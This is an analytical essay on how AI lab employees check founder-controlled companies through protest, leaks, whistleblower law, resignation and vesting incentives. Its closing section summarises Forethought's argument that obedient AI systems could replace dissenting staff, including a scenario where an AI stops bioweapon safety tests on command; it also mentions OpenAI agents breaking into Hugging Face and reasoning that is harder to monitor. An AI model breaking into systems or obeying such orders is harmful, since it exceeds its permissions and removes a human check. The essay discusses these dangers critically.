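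Some people in Washington make roughly this complaint. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer acted as a leader on policy. Other officials were frustrated that AI companies opposed a proposal one month and supported it the next. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the safety accord the company signed in September.

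The usual reply is that researchers add a check where others are missing, and that a founder who controls the shareholder votes is also unelected. His employees cannot pass laws or command anyone, and when they refuse to work on a weapon, the government can go to another supplier, as it did with Project Maven. On this view, a company is less dangerous when its founder has to persuade some of his staff.

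Staff dissent can also aim to leave decisions with government. *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to develop the tools for slowing AI, and its signatories did not propose to operate them. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should determine the pace of progress. Employees who press a company to stop fighting a state bill likewise leave the decision with the legislature. The word "neutered" is therefore rather odd, since OpenAI's main loss was some of its willingness to oppose laws.

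The reply is weaker when staff use their leverage to choose their own leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees overrode a board that had a legal duty to the public, when many employees stood to make money from a share sale. Researchers may also share their employers' blind spots. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues from the left that the industry's open letters that summer pointed towards the same future despite their apparent disagreement.

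The objection is a good reason not to rely on researchers alone, but it doesn't justify wanting them silent. Their dissent is easiest to defend when they decline to do something themselves or ask for rules that bind everyone, including their own company. It is much harder to defend when they threaten to quit to block a law or protect the value of their shares.

### Would it work on Musk or Zuckerberg?

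The successful protests concerned things that the company or its leaders could give up easily. Project Maven was a small contract for Google, and Brockman could keep his $25 million without harming OpenAI's business. In both cases, staff objected to a specific decision, so everyone could tell whether they had got their way. Outsiders were also criticising each decision. When Google's staff challenged the more consequential Pentagon deal of 2026, they also faced a hostile administration, and they lost.

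A founder with voting control could also make minor concessions like these, as Google's experience in 2018 suggests. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of the votes at Alphabet and were still its senior executives. But Pichai ran Google from day to day, and the founders evidently did not care enough about the drone footage contract to insist on keeping it. The staff only had to convince managers that the contract was more trouble than it was worth.

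SpaceX and Meta have no such layer of management between the staff and the owner. Brockman shared power at OpenAI with a chief executive and a board, so he could not order the company to stop when it distanced itself from his political group. Nobody at SpaceX could publish a similar statement about Musk's politics without his consent. Musk also accepted the Pentagon's terms, apparently without a public letter from his own engineers. Zuckerberg seems more tolerant, judging by the Meta employees who signed the July petition and kept their jobs, but he still argued for the opposite policy.

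Employees of either man would probably do best to make a small, specific request about something he does not care much about, while customers or regulators are asking for the same thing. Musk might well drop a minor contract under those conditions. He is much less likely to delay a new model, because he thinks SpaceX must build advanced AI before anyone else.

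## What happens to employees who leak or warn?

Warning someone about a dangerous decision constrains an owner only if that person can act on the warning. At most companies a worried engineer can go to the directors. The directors of Meta and SpaceX cannot overrule the founder, so an engineer there has to reach an outsider, such as a regulator, court, legislator or large customer, or a reporter whose story might prompt one of them to act. American law mostly protects employees who go to officials. Employees who go to reporters have sometimes got faster results, but they have very little legal protection.

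### A leak that changed Meta's chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had already deleted the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said those passages were mistaken and contradicted company policy, but admitted that Meta had not enforced the policy consistently. He also said the company had not revised some other passages Reuters had asked about.

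Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general soon wrote to AI companies about child safety. At the end of August, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted teenagers' access to some of its AI characters.

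This is probably the clearest case of a disclosure changing a decision at a founder-controlled AI company. Meta deleted the worst passages before the story appeared, so the prospect of publication was enough to prompt the change. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, which suggests that the change may have gone against his wishes.

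But hardly anyone would publicly defend the rules about children, and Meta lost little by dropping them. Most safety decisions are harder to explain to a newspaper's readers. A story about Meta halving a safety team's computing budget would have been much less likely to alarm parents or prompt 44 attorneys general to respond. Reuters did not say who supplied the document, so it is unclear whether that person still worked at Meta or suffered for doing so.

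### Agreements not to criticise the company

Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration after she criticised the company in *Careless People*, a memoir published in March 2025 about its leaders and their dealings with China. She had been a director of public policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, until it dismissed her in 2017. Her severance terms included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade her to criticise the company.

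Within days, an emergency arbitrator found that she had probably broken the agreement. He ordered her to stop promoting the book, to stop making disparaging remarks, and to prevent further publication as far as she could. The order did not deal with whether the book was true. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

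The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. In April 2025 she testified to a Senate subcommittee that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said the company was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each disparaging statement. In September, a British member of parliament said the threat had brought her close to bankruptcy, while Meta replied that she had not yet had to pay anything. Few engineers under a similar order could expect a major publisher to keep selling their book.

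Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares that were already theirs. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. It said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

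In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over such concerns, to let staff warn the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and to tolerate public disclosure if those routes failed. Most later arguments about the law also concern the lack of protection for people who warn about legal risks.

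### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a senior position. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's stock market listing, he sued both companies in a California court. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected Grok's safety.

Surprisingly, Kim's complaint is about his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba fired him abruptly, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

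If Kim's account is accurate, the warning failed before it reached the person with the power to act on it. A controlling founder can overrule any manager, so he may sometimes be the best person for an engineer to tell. But the account also helps Kim's lawsuit, because it lets him argue that he was doing what the owner had asked for. Neither company immediately commented on the suit.

Kim's lawyers argue that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, they cite laws on internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. They presumably cite so many areas of law because California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct. The state's newer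 law on AI took effect three months after Kim lost his job.

eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had tested Kim's claims when he filed them, and no ruling had become public by early December. Kim now has a prominent platform as president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Even if he wins the damages he seeks from xAI, a court may not make the company adopt the safeguards he recommended.

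### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI has no controlling founder, but its treatment of dissenting staff is relevant because it had been more tolerant of them than xAI. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

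Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough to use. Each described a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | What the researcher says OpenAI objected to | The researcher's reply |
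|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | This was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, and board members and senior executives knew about the work |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

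On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, to state clearly how staff may work with those evaluators, and to avoid building models whose reasoning is harder for humans to monitor. In a separate post, Balesni called the firings "pretextual", meaning that the official reasons hid the real one.

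In a statement the next day, OpenAI replied that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each of them had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with METR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

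OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It may have had good legal reasons for keeping quiet, but without the details nobody outside the company can tell whether the dismissals were fair. Wang admits that she opened a sensitive email, and Korbak's defence is that the rules were unsettled. OpenAI could therefore be right that they broke its policies, even if they acted in good faith.

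Whoever is right, remaining employees who see OpenAI dismiss three colleagues over contacts with outsiders, and don't know which contacts were the problem, will probably talk to outsiders less. OpenAI could have reduced this fear by publishing exact rules for such conversations, as the three had asked.

The dispute also shows that a leak can hurt the people it might seem to help. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique in OpenAI's new Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues denied supplying the story and wrote that it had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

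An earlier dismissal at OpenAI raised similar suspicions. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product and raised concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases, and that this discourages everyone else. Their argument is persuasive, though an honest employer would also find it hard to prove that it had a different reason.

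### Whom California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules specific to companies that train the most advanced AI models. That month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only companies publicly known to exceed the law's threshold for computing power.

Any employee in California can report a breach of the law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over the matter. SB 53 makes this old right more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties. They must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also follow their published safety frameworks and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An engineer who knows that the company has made such a false statement can now safely report it to the state's Attorney General.

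For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could mean a few specialists or a large share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident where the model does one of the following:

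- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A risk that would kill 40 people does not qualify. Nor do Grok's sexualised images of real people, although an employee could still report them if they broke a law. Early drafts protected a wider group, including contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Dropping contractors was significant because AI companies often use them to test their models.

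SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells a manager, another covered employee with authority to investigate, the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law does not explicitly protect telling the public, even in an emergency. It does not mention outside evaluators either, so it would probably not have protected Korbak if he had warned METR of a catastrophic risk.

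The rules of evidence are more generous to employees, judging by the text of the law on FindLaw. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This partly solves the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe. A court can also temporarily halt the retaliation, taking into account whether the retaliation would frighten other staff, and a company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

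The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. At its early 2026 rate, SpaceX takes in that much revenue in less than 17 seconds. Damages would deter a company more, especially if the researcher it retaliated against had lost valuable shares.

Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and tell them each month what they have done about the report. Every quarter, the company must pass the reports to its officers and directors. This is useful where directors can overrule the chief executive. At SpaceX, Musk would be one of the officers receiving the reports. The requirement excludes any officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, though it is unclear whether giving a dangerous but lawful order counts as wrongdoing. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, particularly if few people are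 allowed to use the system.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argued that the state could still make the law effective by interpreting it broadly, starting with treating anyone whose work touches on safety as a covered employee.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general labour law is broader than California's. It protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. Employees can report to a manager or a public body, including Congress, but they must usually try to tell their employer before reporting outside the company. Illinois widened its law in 2025 and now also protects employees who report such dangers to the government or a supervisor. Both states have new laws on advanced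 AI that take effect at the start of 2027. As in California, these laws will create more legal duties, and employees will be able to report breaches of them.

EU law protects whistleblowers more broadly in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who could face retaliation at work. Protection for relatives matters in AI because couples often both work in the industry. Unlike the American laws above, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

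Whether these rules apply depends on where people work and which law governs their contracts. Most researchers at xAI and Meta's AI units are in the United States, so the EU directive would probably not help them. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law protects many warnings about danger to health and safety.

Musk could also move jobs to a state with weaker protection. Texas's whistleblower statute covers only public employees, and its courts otherwise protect mainly people fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. An engineer who agreed to move from California to Texas could lose a lot of protection while doing the same work.

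### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend something like New York's rule to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if no crime is involved.

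Under the bill, employees could warn a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate them, pay them twice their lost wages and compensate them for other harm. No contract could remove these rights, and employers could not require arbitration before employees sought help under the act. But the bill doesn't mention the press, so it would not have freed Wynn-Williams to promote her book. It also doesn't mention shares, which can be worth far more to an AI researcher than salary.

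The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was not law in early December 2026. Twenty-two groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee considering it in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill between its referral to the committee in May 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a text. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower protections,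 but none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Federal law may already protect some employees who warn of danger. Employees of defence contractors can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general and certain other officials. SpaceX, Google and OpenAI have AI contracts with the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the law covers a danger from a commercial chatbot unrelated to the contract.

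### A dangerous but lawful order

Suppose a researcher at xAI is testing whether a new Grok model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the early results are alarming. Musk orders the company to stop the tests and release the model next week. Before doing so, xAI removes the tests from its published safety framework, gives a reason for the change, as SB 53 requires, and makes no false statements about the tests. Assume no other law forbids the release.

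The table shows whether the law would protect the researcher from retaliation for telling various people. It leaves out the federal rules for defence contractors.

| Person told | Safety tester in California | Engineer in California with no safety duties | Employee in New York | Anyone in the US, if the federal bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State attorney general | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
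| Federal regulator | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | No | No | No | No |
| Reporter or customer | No | No | No | No |

The researcher would do best to tell California's Attorney General rather than a manager at xAI, who works for Musk. But the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. The researcher might therefore keep the job without stopping Musk from releasing the model on schedule. A member of Congress could hold a hearing or question Musk in public, though probably not within a week.

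A reporter could publish the story in time, and a large business customer might then refuse to use the model. If xAI identified the researcher as the source, it could fire him and perhaps sue him for breach of confidence. Identifying him might be easy if only a dozen people knew of the order. He could resign and then speak publicly, as Coxon did at Anthropic, but he would still have to keep the company's secrets, almost certainly including the test results.

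His position would improve if he found that xAI had broken a law. If its sales staff were telling hospitals that the model had passed the cancelled tests, that might be a materially false statement under SB 53, and any employee in California could report it. SpaceX is a public company, so if it had misled investors about the tests, federal securities law would protect a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency that received the report could then investigate the false statement, but it might not have the power to stop the release.

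## Why do most researchers who object stay?

More than 1,300 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by September 2026, but only a handful of researchers have publicly resigned over safety or military work. Some signatories have no dispute with their employer, so they have no reason to leave. Others would give up a great deal of money by leaving, and some would have visa or contract problems. Many think they can do more good inside the company than outside.

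### What an unvested grant does to the price of leaving

AI companies pay senior researchers largely in shares that vest in stages, and someone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Many grants also have a cliff, an initial period of usually 12 months in which nothing vests.

The table shows what a researcher granted $8 million in shares would lose by resigning under three vesting schedules, assuming the share price stays the same.

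| Schedule | Lost by leaving after 11 months | Lost by leaving after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, with a one-year cliff | $8 million | $4 million |
| Four years, monthly, no cliff | $6.2 million | $4 million |
| Two years, monthly, no cliff | $4.3 million | Nothing |

With the cliff, a researcher who objects to something in month 11 gains $2 million by keeping quiet for one more month. Without it, he gains about $167,000. Removing the cliff reduces the loss from resigning only in the first year, whereas a shorter vesting schedule reduces it throughout. Employers usually add new grants as the old ones vest, so the loss seldom falls to zero. It also grows with the share price. If the share price triples, a $4 million loss becomes $12 million.

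A rival company can replace much of what a researcher forfeits by leaving. If it offers $3 million in new shares to someone giving up $4 million in unvested shares, he loses $1 million by moving there, but he would lose the full $4 million by leaving for a university or a charity. Unvested shares therefore discourage researchers from leaving the industry more than from moving to a rival.

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December (Nusca (2025), *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). xAI shortened its vesting period in late summer, after its managers had found it increasingly hard to persuade candidates even to interview (HR Grapevine (2025)). Google and Meta have given some researchers large grants that they could turn into cash within months (Kahn and Goldman (2026), *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira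 Murati’s $12 billion startup*). The companies offered these terms to attract recruits, but an engineer hired on them also has less to lose by objecting in the first year.

Employers can make leaving even more expensive by offering retention bonuses. OpenAI gave one-time awards to some of its best researchers in August 2025, after Zuckerberg tried to recruit them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts OpenAI's largest retention bonuses at $1.5 million.

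### Does getting rich set people free?

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each. When Anthropic listed, its 5,300 or so employees held a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*), and recent recruits presumably had far less.

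Employees could not sell all their shares at once. Eligible staff could sell at most 10% on the first day, and most ordinary employees had to use a preset trading plan with a 60-day wait, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases of shares for about a year from 15 December. Resigning forfeits unvested shares, but an employee who leaves keeps vested shares and can sell them later, so these limits are more a reason to keep quiet than to stay. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, and employees still waiting to sell would not want to push it lower with a public warning.

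Someone with $44 million in vested shares no longer needs a salary, so a listing might make resignations more likely. Palazzolo raised this question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and a few weeks of trading is too short a time to answer it. 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that three prominent members of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, left within two weeks shortly before the listing, one of them for OpenAI. The prospect of a payout did not keep them at the company, though they may have had other reasons to leave.

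Money can also give people a reason to stay even if they do not want it for themselves. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program in which the company matches their donations of shares to charity. An employee who plans to give away most of his shares may stay because of what those shares could fund.

Ordinary pay matters too. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that staff cost Anthropic more than $100,000 per person per month. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how some researchers suspect that such pay will not last, because AI may take over more of their work. That gives them a good reason to earn as much as possible now and put off any quarrel with their employer.

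### Visas, non-competes and trade secrets

Many foreign researchers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which requires an employer to sponsor it. If the job ends, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave the country. A rival AI company can file a new petition quickly, but a researcher who leaves to write a book or campaign for regulation has no such sponsor. Those waiting for permanent residence through their employer may have to repeat part of the process if they change jobs, and the wait can exceed a decade for people born in India. The government publishes H-1B approvals for whole companies but not for their AI teams, so it is hard to say how many researchers at xAI or Meta are in this position.

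A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. California law voids nearly all of them, except for people who sell a business, so a Meta researcher there can leave for OpenAI immediately. Courts in Britain and in Texas, where Musk has moved much of his business, enforce clauses that they consider reasonable. Google DeepMind has used such clauses in Britain. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes staff who had to wait months after quitting before they could join a competitor, and some senior researchers who spent a full year on paid "garden leave". Google defended the clauses as standard.

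Researchers are still paid during garden leave, but a year is a long time to be away from this field. Garden leave also weakens a threat to quit, since the owner knows that no competitor will benefit for months. But a non-compete doesn't stop someone who wants to leave AI altogether.

Employers in California have to rely on trade-secret law instead. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw secrets out of job candidates. Researchers can take their general skills to any employer, but even an honest one might fear the cost of proving that he took nothing else.

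### How many leave, and where do they go?

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online data. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's 2025 count of engineers hired for each one lost. Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers, made a similar count for researchers and advanced engineers, which appears in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

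| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Hired per researcher or advanced engineer lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind only) | 1.17 | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both firms put Anthropic first, but they disagree about its ratio by a factor of eight. Part of the gap must exist because they count different people. Zeki covers 20,900 people at ten companies and leaves out managers and non-technical staff, while SignalFire's figure is for engineers in general. Zeki relies on public information and may miss people. Both firms have a commercial interest in making their data look revealing.

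Ratios of hires to departures also depend as much on growth as on loyalty. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 has a ratio of ten if it hires 1,000 and one if it hires 100, though the same share of staff left in both cases. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If those rates also held in 2025, Anthropic's departures that year equaled about 7% of its headcount at the start of the year, and OpenAI's about 21%.

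The retention percentages are better for this purpose but old. TechRepublic describes Anthropic's group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, but Fortune (2025) describes the groups as people hired over the previous two years. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gives no retention rates for individual AI companies and notes that LinkedIn does not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta. The report puts yearly turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. None of these figures shows why people left, and the published comparisons include no rate for xAI.

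Most of those who do leave keep building advanced AI. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, Zeki found that 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, so each move probably slows the industry a little, but the new employer gains the person's skill and some of the old employer's know-how. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind modern language models, with part of his team. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

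Moves like these can still act as a check if people go to owners they trust more. By SignalFire's 2025 count, eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain some of this, but so may its shares, which were not yet publicly traded, and the larger staffs at DeepMind and OpenAI. The DeepMind staff who went to Meta, by contrast, left a company with a hired chief executive for one where the founder decides. Few of them were probably choosing an owner on principle, since current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash offers, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race.

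### Is it better to stay?

The usual argument for staying is that someone else would take the job. If the replacement is nearly as able but worries less about the dangers, the model arrives at about the same time and the company has one critic fewer. Researchers who stay may also be there for decisive arguments that outsiders would know nothing about, such as whether to release a system after alarming tests. Curi's account of employees who, without resigning, moved OpenAI towards accepting regulation is probably the best recent evidence for this view.

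This argument for staying is in tension with itself, because an owner can also ignore easily replaced researchers at the decisive moment, while quitting now would slow the company down if they are hard to replace. The argument is consistent only if one departure matters little and a large, coordinated one matters a lot, so a researcher who stays for this reason ought to be talking to colleagues about what they would do together.

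Critics of staying point out that the objector's work makes the system more capable every month. The presence of respected safety researchers like him also makes the company look more responsible to recruits, customers and governments. An objector who stays so that he can act at a decisive moment can keep concluding that it hasn't arrived, and the company may get rid of him before it does. Someone with millions in unvested shares has a strong motive to find the case for staying convincing. That does not make the case wrong, but he should probably trust his own judgement of it rather less.

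Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- How long posts stay empty after a worried researcher leaves, and whether anonymous surveys find the successor less worried.
- How often an internal objection has delayed or changed a release. Companies know this but seldom publish it.
- Whether new recruits joined partly because well-known safety researchers worked there.
- Whether people who write down in advance what would make them resign actually do so when it happens.

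No company seems to have published such evidence, so the answer has to depend on the job. A safety tester who can delay a release has a good case for staying, but an engineer who speeds up training and has no say over how the company uses the result has a weak one. He could ask to move to safety work, so that he stays at the company but no longer contributes to the work he objects to.

### Who is left after the objectors go

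Hirschman's worry about a school losing its most demanding parents applies fairly strongly here. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers object to its conduct. Each year 40% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave, and one in ten of their replacements is an objector. The company has about 20 objectors after one year and about 14 after two.

The effect on collective action can be more sudden. In the earlier example of an open letter, if one of the 50 people willing to sign first had resigned, the other 250 would not have joined. Real colleagues don't decide by such exact numbers, but a few early departures could still prevent a much larger protest.

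This process appears to be real but reversible. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around 2021, reportedly because they feared it was growing too fast without adequate safeguards. OpenAI lost some of its most worried people, but nearly 400 of its employees still signed the 2026 petition. It had hired thousands of people since the founders left, and some employees who weren't worried about AI in 2021 had presumably become worried as the models improved.

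DeepMind's staff lost a senior ally in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, the chief scientist who had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, left to start a company with three other prominent Google researchers. There is no sign that he left over the military contract, but employees who oppose the next one will need someone else to take their case to senior leadership.

Companies also choose whom to hire. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei has reportedly worried that people come for the money. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company divided between true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers) and people hoping to profit from the listing.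 An interview question is a weak filter, since anyone who wants the shares can guess the right answer. A controlling founder could also screen candidates, and might prefer those who are unlikely to argue with him.

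## Would automated AI research end employee leverage?

A controlling founder can replace his critics with people who argue less, but he still needs employees. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems with little human labour, could change that. If software that follows his instructions can build the company's next model, employees can do him little harm by quitting, and fewer of them know enough to warn anyone about what he is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working towards such systems and, by their own measurements, made partial progress in 2026.

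### The argument from loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the reasoning most fully. The three were writing mainly about how a small group might seize control of a country, but the steps carry over to a company:

1. Rulers have always needed many people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Sharp also argued, and their reluctance to follow unethical orders limits what he can do.
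2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do these people's work.
3. Whoever controls the systems could make them loyal to one person. Human staff give their loyalty on conditions and can withdraw it.
4. Strikes and resignations then lose their force, because AI systems fill the gaps.
5. Fewer humans are left who know what is going on and could report it.

In an interview with Filan on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson added that people who want to concentrate power have to give their supporters a justification, which rules out the most brazen moves. Musk's argument that SpaceX must build advanced AI first is one such justification. Davidson also mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thought a future regime might avoid this problem by automating the work of people who refused to cooperate.

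A founder with most of the votes already has the legal right to run his company, so he would need only AI that carries out any lawful instruction from management, not AI that is secretly devoted to him. A coup leader needs more, because his soldiers, human or artificial, must be willing to break the law for him.

Forethought describes how a company might arrive at this without anyone planning to seize power. In its scenario, an AI developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits beyond the law, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity, so the finished system obeys orders that are unethical but legal. Musk's hypothetical order to cancel the biological-weapon tests and release Grok would be one such order. A human tester might refuse it or warn somebody, but this system would stop the tests.

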